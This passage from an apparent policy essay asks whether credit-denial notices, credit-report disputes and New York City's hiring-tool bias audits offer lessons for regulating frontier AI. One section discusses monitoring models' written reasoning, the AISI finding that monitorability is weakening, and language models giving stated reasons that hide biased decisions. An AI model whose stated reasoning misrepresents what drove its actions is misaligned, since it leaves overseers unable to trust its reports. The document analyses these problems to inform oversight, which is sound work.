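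When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the data scientists either relied on arbitrary rules of thumb, such as preferring a favourite method, or admitted that they didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. A lender would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods that agree can both be wrong.

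The larger worry for a regulator is that the lender chooses the explanation method. US rules do not prescribe one, so a lender could try several and report the reasons that look least bad for it. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of their methods but, as Blattner and colleagues note, did not specify how. Examiners could reasonably start with the neighbour test, which they can run without knowing the true reasons for a decision.

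### What applicants gain

Most experiments on applicants measure whether a process seems fair to them, which is much easier than measuring whether they can overturn a bad decision. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people descriptions of a fictional loan approval process. The descriptions varied in whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the algorithm and whether the applicant could appeal. Some participants read about a home loan and others about a holiday loan.

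Explanations improved people's view of the information they received, and a right to appeal improved their view of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight improved either, or that the purpose of the loan mattered. If half the 267 participants saw each version, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.34 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit from oversight. Even with an appeal process, participants could give low ratings to their voice in the procedure and their influence on its outcome.

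A later experiment found that involving a human did affect how people saw the decision-maker. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who let out holiday homes, followed by an experiment in which 223 participants were asked about a city that uses an algorithm to detect illegal holiday rentals. Participants considered a human working with an algorithm more able and more benevolent than an algorithm alone, and those who thought the decision-maker able and honest also tended to think the process fair. In the earlier study, a human stepped in only when the algorithm was unsure, and the setting was a bank rather than a city, so the two results need not conflict. Neither experiment required the human to be good at finding errors.

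People's preferences are not a reliable guide to which explanations help them. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants rated complete explanations highest overall, but in the loan scenario counterfactual explanations were among the most popular. These tell the applicant what would have changed the result, for instance that she would have got the loan if she had a job and a higher income. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) reports that counterfactual explanations helped people perform a task with software that predicts the outcomes of business processes, but scored poorly on satisfaction and simplicity. The FinRegLab tests suggest that for a complex model, a short and truthful counterfactual explanation often does not exist.

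Partial explanations can also mislead people. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies language models' explanations of denials and notes that an applicant who learns only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix it, reapply and be refused again. It recommends naming every reason, or at least saying that there are others. The readers in the experiment were also language models, so the study doesn't show how often real applicants would make this mistake. US rules discourage lenders from listing more than four reasons, so a notice can leave some out.

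A person can also know how to satisfy a rule without having grounds to challenge it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far counterfactual explanations help people contest a decision. If the bank tells the woman that two more years at her address would have secured the loan, she knows what to do, but not whether the bank has her address right or whether that factor should count as much as it does.

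*Beyond Explanation* (2026) uses the term "explanation without evidence" for one version of this problem, in which a person receives a reason but cannot verify it. It also describes appeals that have no clear criteria for success. Among the cases it could observe, access to evidence was strongly associated with a successful challenge. This is the most direct evidence here on whether challenges succeed, but it does not come from an experiment. People who obtain evidence may also have better lawyers or stronger claims, and cases that nobody pursued are mostly missing from the record. Still, the finding helps explain why the FCRA gives a refused applicant a copy of her credit file as well as a reason.

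Participants in these experiments have not lost a real loan, so the results don't show how many applicants would read a notice, how many would give up before appealing, or whether a bank would change its behaviour because it expects appeals. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, notes that most studies have tested explanations separately from the right to contest a decision. *Beyond XAI* (2023) similarly argues that explanations meant for contestation need a well-defined decision to contest, which the substitute tasks used in laboratories often lack. Safeguards could work less well in practice than in the experiments, because people are busy and notices are vague. They could also work better, because a lender that must justify its refusals may build a simpler model.

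### What human reviewers catch

A reviewer is useful only if she overrides wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer reverses 30% of the 1,000 at random. She corrects 30 of the 100 errors and spoils 270 of the 900 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 90% to 66%. An auditor who saw only the 300 reversals might wrongly conclude that she was reviewing carefully.

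Explanations are supposed to help reviewers tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2023) found that explanations listing the important inputs changed how fair people thought the AI was, and that perceived fairness was related to how often they followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not enable people to tell which recommendations were correct. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes.

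In the business-process experiment, participants agreed with the AI somewhat less when they were given explanations based on important inputs (an effect size of about 0.3, p = 0.025). The effect was not significant in the high-accuracy group, and no explanation style significantly changed how confident participants were. Lower agreement would be good if participants had become more sceptical of unreliable advice in particular, but the fall alone does not show this, because a reviewer who rejected recommendations at random would also agree less often.

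*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) is more optimistic. Its 48 participants, who were recruited online and were not judges, made parole decisions alone, with an AI's help, and with the AI plus an explanation of how biased its advice was. The researchers generated the explanations with random numbers, so the experiment tests how people respond to a warning of bias. A real tool would also have to produce a correct warning.

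Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) goes further, arguing that because human review is weak, policies that require it make things worse by giving agencies a false sense of security. Green surveyed 41 policies and argues that they assume, without examining it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. An agency can adopt a faulty tool because a human will check it, and when the tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility. Green would make institutions the main safeguard instead of individual reviewers. The 2025 experiment on holiday rentals lends his argument some support, since participants thought better of the decision-maker merely because a human was involved.

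One reply is that review on appeal differs from routine review of every decision. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong refusals but also reverses 20% of right ones. If she checks 1,000 refusals of which 100 are wrong, she corrects 60 and wrongly reverses 180, adding 120 errors overall. If she instead sees 1,000 appeals, half of them against wrong refusals because applicants can often tell when something is wrong, she corrects 300 and wrongly reverses 100, removing 200 errors overall. Green's argument is therefore more persuasive against having a human approve every output than against a right to contest, provided that wrongly refused applicants are more likely to appeal. Those who never learn that their file contained an error won't be.

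### Models that write out their reasoning

Feature attribution works on a credit model because the model receives the same list of inputs for every applicant and returns one number. A tester can change one input, run the model again and compare the results. A frontier model may instead receive a long conversation, a folder of documents and whatever it finds on the internet, and then take many actions in a row, so there is no fixed list of factors to rank.

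A tester could treat each word as an input, as Krishna and colleagues did with an early language network that sorted news sentences by topic. For most pairs of explanation methods, fewer than one in ten of the top words had the same rank in both explanations. That network is outdated, but disagreement seemed to grow with the number of inputs, and a frontier model has far more of them.

Many general models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends reading this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Unlike the recipient of an adverse action notice, a monitor can read the reasoning as the model works and stop an action before it does harm.

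But the stated reason for a decision may not be what produced it. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested language models on mortgage applications and found that they gave more reasons for denying applications from minority neighbourhoods than comparable ones from white neighbourhoods. One model cited credit history although its instructions contained no credit information. Different models relied more on the category "Other", which an applicant can hardly dispute. Anyone who read only the stated reasons would have missed the pattern, which the researchers found by comparing many applications.

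Some of a model's reasoning may also never be written down. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how far people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. If models did more of their reasoning without writing it out, a law requiring developers to keep and disclose written reasoning would lose much of its value, even if every developer obeyed it.

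Human review is also difficult with frontier models. If one action in 100,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 1,100 false alarms for each dangerous action she catches. In credit decisions, applicants' appeals help identify which cases to review, but with frontier models an automated monitor has to pick out the suspicious ones. The reviewer then depends on a second AI system and has to judge whether it is reliable.

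Explaining a decision to the person affected can also be dangerous. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* observes that listing every reason for refusing someone access to a computer system reveals more about the rules to an attacker, whereas an applicant for benefits should hear every reason. When a frontier model refuses a user's request for pathogen data, the user is in some cases more like the attacker.

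Testing explanations against behaviour is the most promising practice to carry over. If a model deletes a file and its written reasoning cites an instruction as the cause, a tester can remove the instruction and run the task again. If the model still deletes the file, the instruction was not necessary, and the tester has reason to look for another cause. This applies the FinRegLab researchers' second test in a new setting, but it would take more than one run because general models can respond differently to the same prompt. An agency that had made lenders pass such tests would have experience to offer a frontier regulator. However, the CFPB told lenders in its circular to validate their explanations but did not set a test, so credit regulation had little established practice to pass on.

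## Credit denials and disputes in practice

Lenders had to derive reasons from credit scores long before anyone applied SHAP to a credit model. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve journal Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes a 1976 Senate report on two hoped-for benefits of requiring lenders to give reasons. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal would be less likely to discriminate, and refused applicants would learn where their credit falls short. Fifty years of practice can show what experiments cannot, such as how companies behave when they no longer expect anyone to check.

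### From a score to a list of reasons

The CFPB commentary on Regulation B, which implements ECOA, describes two acceptable methods for picking the main reasons behind a low score. In each, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and lists the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The average can be for all applicants or only for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The commentary also permits any other method that gives substantially similar results to either.

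The choice can matter a good deal. Suppose the bank that refused the woman with the leaking roof uses a scorecard with six factors and a pass mark of 200 (the figures are invented).

| Factor | Her points | Average for those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average for all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 55 | 5 | 75 | 25 |
| Card balances | 20 | 35 | 15 | 40 | 20 |
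| Time at address | 10 | 24 | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| Time in job | 25 | 37 | 12 | 35 | 10 |
| Recent credit applications | 20 | 24 | 4 | 38 | 18 |
| Age of oldest account | 30 | 27 | −3 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 155 | 202 | 47 | 240 | 85 |

If the bank lists three reasons, the first method gives card balances, time at address and time in job. The second gives payment history, card balances and recent credit applications. Only card balances appear on both lists, and the bank may send her either one. The lists differ because people who barely pass this scorecard tend to have mediocre payment records and make up for them with long stays in one home and one job. Her payment history is nearly normal compared with theirs, though it is her worst factor when she is compared with everyone.

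With four reasons, the most that the commentary considers helpful, the two lists would have three in common.

This scorecard only adds up points, so SHAP would reproduce the last column exactly. Explanation methods therefore disagree even about a model that anyone could work through by hand, and an examiner checking a notice has to know which comparison the lender made.

The woman might respond differently to the two notices. After the first, she might wait until she had spent longer at her address and in her job. After the second, she would concentrate on paying her bills on time and stop applying for credit elsewhere. The bank does not have to tell her that she was 45 points short or how many points she lost on each factor. "Length of residence" is also vaguer than the Senate report's example of a helpful reason, an applicant's "short residence in the area".

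If the bank used a credit score in refusing her, the FCRA also requires it to give her the score and a second list, of up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. According to the commentary, disclosing these factors does not satisfy the bank's separate duty to give reasons for the refusal. If her application passed the scorecard but a loan officer then turned it down, those reasons must come from what the officer reviewed.

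### The circulars on algorithms

The CFPB twice told lenders that using complex models did not loosen these rules. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), as summarised in Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, said that lenders using complex algorithms, including AI, in any part of a credit decision must still give specific reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the official sample forms if the reasons there do not accurately and specifically identify the real ones. For example, a lender whose model refused someone because of the pattern of cash flows in her bank account could not just choose the closest reason on the checklist.

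The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, and both appear in its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The notice of withdrawal in the Federal Register (2025) gives three reasons. The CFPB now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance. It is cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require, so it has less need to issue guidance. And it does not think firms' reliance on non-binding documents is a reason to keep them. The notice adds that the withdrawals are not necessarily final, because the CFPB is still reviewing the guidance.

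The legal duty has not changed. The commentary makes no exception for models that are hard to understand, so a lender that cannot identify the factors its model scored would still break the rule. But the CFPB is less likely to pursue such a lender, because it has said that it will not prioritise action against firms that depart from the withdrawn guidance. Other federal regulators and the states share some of its jurisdiction and could still act.

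The CFPB's 2022 circular bears on whether credit safeguards can transfer to frontier AI because it reminded creditors to validate their explanation methods, and that reminder could have grown into a standard test. A frontier AI regulator looking for ways to check a company's account of its own model would now find less to copy from the CFPB than in 2024.

### A dispute, step by step

The CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises people who find a mistake in their credit file to contact both the credit bureau that compiled the file and the company that supplied the information (the furnisher). The bureau passes the dispute to the furnisher, which checks its own records and replies. The bureau then corrects, deletes or confirms the item, normally within the 30 days set by the FCRA. Someone who disagrees with the result can send more evidence, complain to the CFPB or sue.

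The CFPB forwards the complaint to the bureau but does not decide who is right. The bureau has 15 days to answer, or 60 if it needs longer, and chooses the category for its own answer. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) uses "closed with non-monetary relief" for changes such as a corrected file, and "closed with explanation" for a written reason without relief. A bureau can also send a complaint back with an administrative response, for example if it suspects fraud or thinks an unauthorised third party filed it.

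ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, followed one dispute through all these steps. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found a $240,000 student loan on her credit report that belonged to her ex-husband. Her score had fallen by about 85 points, and she was hoping to buy a more accessible home for herself and her disabled father. She disputed the debt twice with the three large bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and then complained to the CFPB in June 2025. All three replied that they had verified the debt as hers, but did not address the documents she had sent.

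In December she tried again by certified mail and enclosed a letter in which the account manager for the loan said she was not responsible for the loan. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her. In January 2026 she sued all three. TransUnion told ProPublica that it cannot change information without sufficient documents and clear instructions from the consumer.

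Her case shows a weakness in the procedure. The bureau asks the furnisher whether the furnisher's own record is right, so the furnisher can confirm a mistake in good faith. Only someone who reads the consumer's documents is likely to catch it, and reading takes time. ProPublica reports that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers to respond to disputes covering 38 million items. That is about 222,000 items per worker, or one every 32 seconds in a 2,000-hour working year. Software presumably dealt with most of them, and TransUnion says it has since added staff but would not say how many.

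### What happened when a thousand people checked

The best evidence on how often disputes succeed comes from a study that Congress required of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. As the FTC describes it, participants examined their reports from all three bureaus, picked out errors that might affect their scores and disputed them under the FCRA. The researchers then compared the old reports and scores with the new ones. Hunton's *FTC study reports on inaccuracies in consumer credit reports* gives the counts for the 1,001 participants.

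| Outcome | People | Share of all participants | Share of those who reported an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a potentially material error | 262 | 26% | 100% |
| Had a report changed after the dispute | 206 | 21% | 79% |
| Had a different credit score as a result | 129 | 13% | 49% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5% | 20% |

The dispute process worked fairly well for people who used it. Of those who reported an error, nearly four in five had their file changed, and one in five moved to a tier in which a lender might offer a lower rate on a car loan. Only one in 20 of all participants moved to such a tier, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. But if 200 million adults have credit files, 5% of them is ten million people.

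The study is an imperfect measure of accuracy. A change to a report does not prove that the report contained an error, because a bureau must also delete information it cannot verify. People have little reason to report mistakes that help them, so the study provides little evidence about those. The FTC also encouraged participants to dispute what they found, which most people are never encouraged to do. The results show how well the process can work for people who check their files and persist, but they probably overstate how well it works for everyone else.

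In 2015 the FTC reported on a follow-up survey of 121 participants who still had at least one unresolved dispute. Of these, 37 now accepted the disputed information as correct, so some of the disputes that bureaus reject are mistaken. The other 84 still believed that at least part of it was wrong; 38 of them planned to continue their disputes, 42 planned to give up and four were undecided. The survey recorded what people believed, so we cannot tell from it how many of the 84 were right.

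When people give up on disputes, as 42 planned to, the number of unresolved disputes falls just as it would if the bureaus had corrected the errors. The number of open cases can therefore make the system look better than it is. The survey also found that negative items a bureau had removed in the first study had come back in two cases, or about 1% of the people concerned, so corrections usually lasted.

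### More complaints, less relief at two bureaus

Complaints have grown sharply since that study. The CFPB received about 352,000 complaints about all financial products in 2019. In 2025 it received about 5.8 million about credit or consumer reporting alone, 88% of that year's total, and about 5.1 million of these concerned the three large bureaus. The number of people who complained is smaller, because one person can name up to four companies on a single form and can file more complaints later.

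ProPublica analysed how the bureaus closed these complaints and found that two bureaus had become much less likely to give relief. Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate was fairly steady for several years, then started falling in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax showed no similar decline. Slow responses do not explain the drops, because ProPublica's data ran to 23 February 2026, when the 60-day limit had passed for nearly all of the 2025 complaints.

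The bureaus replied that many complaints are illegitimate, and blamed credit repair companies, which charge people to challenge negative information on their reports even when it is accurate. Experian said it investigates all legitimate complaints, but did not answer specific questions about its decline in relief. TransUnion said it had recently begun to redirect poorly documented third-party complaints to an internal channel. The CFPB agrees that bots and credit repair firms have swamped the system, and adds in its annual report that large language models and AI agents help bad actors flood it with duplicate and spurious complaints. However, ProPublica notes that the CFPB and a House subcommittee had earlier found that the bureaus' methods of spotting third parties were too broad and led them to dismiss legitimate complaints too.

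The CFPB also points to a rise in the complaints that the three bureaus closed with non-monetary relief, from more than 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025.

These figures are consistent because they measure different things. The CFPB counts the complaints that ended in relief, while ProPublica divides that number by all complaints, separately for each company. In 2025, about 2.1 million of the 5.1 million complaints about the three bureaus ended in relief, a combined rate of 41%. In 2024, 1.3 million ended in relief, and the CFPB received about 3.2 million complaints about all companies and products. The bureaus' relief rate that year would have been 41% if all of those complaints had concerned them, but many concerned banks and debt collectors, so the rate was probably higher. If the bureaus' share of all complaints was the same in both years, their 2024 rate was about 53%. The number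 of complaints that ended in relief therefore rose by about 60%, while the share probably fell.

The combined rate also obscures the collapse in Experian's relief rate. If the 5.1 million complaints were spread evenly, each bureau received 1.7 million, and Experian gave relief in fewer than 17,000 cases. Equifax and TransUnion would then have needed an average rate of about 61% to produce the combined rate. ProPublica's count of more than 2.7 million credit-reporting complaints without relief since January 2025 can mislead in the opposite direction, because it would have grown with the volume of complaints even if the bureaus had treated each one as they did before.

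Later figures may look worse. *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026), an investigation by the New York broadcaster News 12, found that complaints were rising and fewer consumers were getting relief. It covers one region, so it does not disprove the national total for 2025.

### Could mass filing explain the fall?

Baseless complaints lower the relief rate because they add to the total and seldom deserve relief. If 20 of every 100 complaints end in relief, adding 100 baseless ones cuts the rate to 10%. Baseless filings would have to increase the total more than twentyfold to push the rate below 1%, but complaints to the CFPB only about doubled between 2024 and 2025. Mass filing could explain a halving like TransUnion's, although Equifax presumably faced a similar increase. It cannot explain Experian's fall unless Experian also began rejecting complaints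 it would once have upheld, or labeling its responses differently.

Companies may have labelled similar outcomes differently. The CFPB says that companies used different definitions of non-monetary relief, and its annual report found that when the category did not fit the response, companies had most often chosen "closed with explanation" although the consumer had received relief. Experian may therefore have corrected more files than its rate suggests. But the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) shows that Experian recorded fewer cases of relief and more administrative responses, which means that it sent more complaints back without a substantive answer. According to Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026), the CFPB announced a new manual for companies in June 2026. The manual should make the categories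 more consistent in future, but it will not correct the 2025 figures.

The CFPB also objects that people use its complaint system to avoid first disputing errors with the bureaus, which the FCRA expects them to do. Early in 2026, a week after a letter from the bureaus' trade association, the CFPB added three notices that people must click through before they complain. The notices warn that a bureau may ignore anyone who has not disputed the error with it directly. The association says that a similar notice appeared briefly around 2012 and that the change is needed to stop widespread misuse.

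The bureaus' own records support this objection to different degrees. About 90% of complainants said they had already tried to resolve the problem. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed a previous dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Experian confirmed one about as often as consumers reported one, and in most months more often. Experian's records thus best supported the claim that people had used the proper procedure, but it had the lowest relief rate.

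### What enforcement seems to have changed

ProPublica links the fall in relief to the decline of the CFPB. In February 2025 Russell Vought, a White House official, took over as its acting director and ordered it to stop nearly all its work. The CFPB then froze investigations, dropped enforcement actions and tried to dismiss most of its staff, though a lawsuit has so far blocked some of the cuts.

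The three bureaus were in different legal positions when this happened. Equifax had just agreed to pay $15 million and operate under a consent order, a binding settlement that lets the regulator oversee its compliance for years. Experian faced a new CFPB lawsuit over its handling of disputes and called the suit completely without merit. The CFPB had approved an action against TransUnion in July 2024 but never brought it, and settlement talks ended soon after the change of administration. Only Equifax kept giving relief at about its old rate.

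This resembles a natural experiment with only three subjects. The consent order did not specifically mention complaints that came through the CFPB, and it gave Equifax about a year to make many of the changes, so its terms are unlikely to explain everything Equifax did in 2025. Equifax may also have worked differently from the start. Experian's relief rate collapsed while the lawsuit against it was still active, which further complicates the comparison. A company that expects to win in court, or expects the regulator to lose interest, has less reason to change than one that must show compliance for five years.

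The earlier rise in relief strengthens the case for enforcement. In 2021 all three bureaus answered most complaints with administrative responses. In 2022 the CFPB published a critical report and guidance on investigating disputes, and that year all three began to give substantive responses to most complaints. Relief rates under the Biden administration rose to about ten times their 2020 level. The statutory duty to investigate was the same throughout. A change in the kind of complaints might explain part of the rise or part of the fall, but it would be an odd coincidence if it explained both.

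Chi Chi Wu of NCLC, a plaintiff in the lawsuit over the cuts, told ProPublica that only a lawsuit or a regulator makes the bureaus put in any effort. That is somewhat too strong, since Equifax and TransUnion still gave relief in many cases in 2025. But the record suggests that the wording of the duty matters less than whether companies expect someone to examine how they carry it out. The CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on reasonable investigations, as it did its circulars on algorithms.

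### Corrected files and uncorrected causes

A successful dispute corrects one file, but to repair the system, someone has to notice that many disputes have the same cause and then remove it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a lender's software reports 10,000 repaid loans as unpaid. If 300 borrowers dispute the error and all win, 9,700 files are still wrong and the software keeps making the same mistake. But a credit bureau that sorted disputes by the company that supplied the data would see 300 similar cases from one lender and could ask it to correct all the affected files.

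There is little sign that the bureaus routinely do this. Since 2012 the CFPB's complaint system has included a field for bureaus to record whether an earlier investigation found that the furnisher had made an error. Between January 2024 and June 2025 only Equifax recorded any furnisher errors. With so many complaints, the other two probably found some but did not record them. The CFPB also found that bureaus had used some replies more than 1,000 times each, word for word or nearly so. Such replies may be right for standard complaints, but the regulator can't learn from them what went wrong.

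The Equifax consent order is the clearest attempt at system repair. Equifax agreed to improve the website where people file disputes, to stop relying on faulty information from creditors and to stop automatically dismissing repeated disputes from the same person. These changes should also help people who never complained. They came from an investigation by the regulator, the CFPB. Complaints may have helped to start it, because the CFPB uses them to assess risks at companies and decide where to act. Individual disputes can therefore contribute to repair, but this seems to require an institution that collects them, looks for patterns and can order a remedy.

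It is unknown whether credit files have become more accurate. The FTC's 2015 study was the last of the six that Congress required, so that series has no later error rate to compare with the first. Complaint counts are a poor substitute because they also depend on how many people know about the system and how many firms file on their behalf.

Outsiders could also look for patterns in complaints. For more than a decade, the CFPB published complainants' accounts of their problems if they agreed. ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026) describes how these accounts helped two reporters find a little-known lending operation in Wisconsin that charged around 600% a year and that they estimated was involved in thousands of bankruptcies annually. The CFPB stopped publishing the accounts on 14 August 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations*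 (2026) reports that the agency considers them of little use to the public, sometimes misleading and unfairly harmful to companies' reputations. The objection has some force, because the accounts are unverified and one-sided, but reporters could use them to find leads even if they weren't a representative sample.

A frontier AI law that requires developers to investigate reports of dangerous behaviour could have the same problem. A developer might close each report by adjusting the model's answer to one prompt without fixing the underlying fault. To detect this, a regulator would need comparable reports and the power to inspect the developer's work between incidents. In the US, ProPublica notes, the FTC can bring cases against credit bureaus but cannot routinely supervise them as the CFPB could. An agency that can only sue after the event learns about most failures late, perhaps too late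 to prevent a catastrophe.

The record also weakens the case for putting the safeguards first. The CFPB took years to build pressure on the credit bureaus, and a new administration undid much of it within months. If a government spent three years building regulatory capacity on credit before turning to frontier models, some of that capacity might be gone by the time it was needed. A consent order with five years to run seems to have held up better than guidance, which the CFPB could withdraw with a single notice.

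## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

Adverse action notices and credit disputes help only if a refused applicant looks into her own case. A bias audit covers everyone a tool has assessed, so it can expose a disparity that no single applicant could see. New York City was the first place to require such audits of commercial hiring software, and it has enforced the requirement, Local Law 144, since 5 July 2023. Researchers and state auditors have since shown where the law fails and, in part, why.

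### Who must audit, and what they must publish

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods and "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, says that the law covers jobs based at an office in the city and fully remote jobs attached to such an office. The law covers tools that screen résumés, even if a person makes the final choice, but not tools that search a résumé bank for people to invite, because those people have not yet applied.

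Whether an employer needs an audit depends largely on whether its tool "substantially assists" hiring decisions. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, an archive copy of the final rule, lists three ways to meet this test. The employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Suppose two companies buy the same résumé scorer. One gives the score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each. The other gives the score 30%, the first interview 40% and the second 30%. Only the first company needs an audit, because it gives the score more weight than any other criterion.

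An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The vendor that built the tool does not have to commission an audit, but it may do so and share the audit with customers. Auditors must not have helped to build or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. They do not need a licence, and DCWP does not keep a list of approved auditors.

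The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. If the tool scores people rather than simply accepting or rejecting them, the auditor bases the ratios on the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor excludes people whose sex or race is unknown from the calculations but must report how many there are.

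The employer then posts a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the numbers, rates and ratios for each group. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process if one is available, but the rule does not require the employer to provide one. Some descriptions of the law therefore overstate it when they mention a right to opt out.

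No audit result violates Local Law 144, which, according to DCWP, "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but DCWP does not enforce them and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. DCWP's penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day are for missing audits, summaries and notices.

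### 391 employers, 18 reports

The law is supposed to work by making audit results public, so that applicants avoid biased tools and employers and vendors choose fairer ones. This requires applicants to find the reports, and *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they could. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for reports and notices from 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might, and the researchers checked what they found. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports also wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed, which turned up two more audit reports.

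| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such openings at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. Students who gave up on finding an audit report had clicked through 19 pages on average.

Wright and colleagues explain why the figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no public report may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, or posted them where they are hard to find. An employer with no notice on its website may have sent one by email. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies to a given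 employer. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

Nobody knows how many employers the law covers. If a quarter of the 267 employers with openings in the city used a covered tool, about 67 should have published a report, and the 14 reports would mean that 21% complied. If only 14 used one, all of them complied. Of the 26 employers that answered the letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, not for jobs in New York. The law had changed that employer's behaviour, but outsiders could not tell it from an employer that was ignoring the law.

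These were mostly employers of graduates, studied a few months after enforcement began, so the rates could differ for warehouse jobs or in later years. But reports stayed scarce. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, found 44 reports in a search lasting well over a year. They came from 31 organisations, including about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

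### Reasons not to publish

In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. The published audits are probably not typical, because people who work in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall short of the rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

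Selective publication can make low ratios look much rarer than they are. Suppose that 100 employers audit their tools and 40 find a ratio below 0.8. If only 8 of those 40 publish their audits, while 48 of the other 60 do, then 8 of the 56 public reports, or 14%, contain a low ratio.

The law gives employers a reason to withhold bad audit results. It requires them to publish figures that could help someone sue them for discrimination, but doesn't protect them from such a suit. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination case can cost far more. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client with a bad result not to publish it and to risk the fine, especially if the city seldom checks.

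### What auditors said about their work

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), reports interviews with 16 people who conducted audits, prepared companies for them or advised on the law. Most approved of the law's aims but thought it worked badly. One compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out awful but makes the later ones better.

Several interviewees blamed the narrow definition of a covered tool. Those who knew how the city had drafted the law said vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it. The public comments on the draft rule fit this account. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist" because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups asked the city to keep the words, and it kept them.

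Auditors also had trouble getting data. The employer has to commission the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and has no duty under the law to share them. One auditor described having to be aggressive with vendors, and others ran into non-disclosure agreements. DCWP gave so little guidance on choosing data that, according to one auditor, anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave excellent results. DCWP forbids auditors to guess people's sex or race, but some inferred it from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because women make up about half of the US population.

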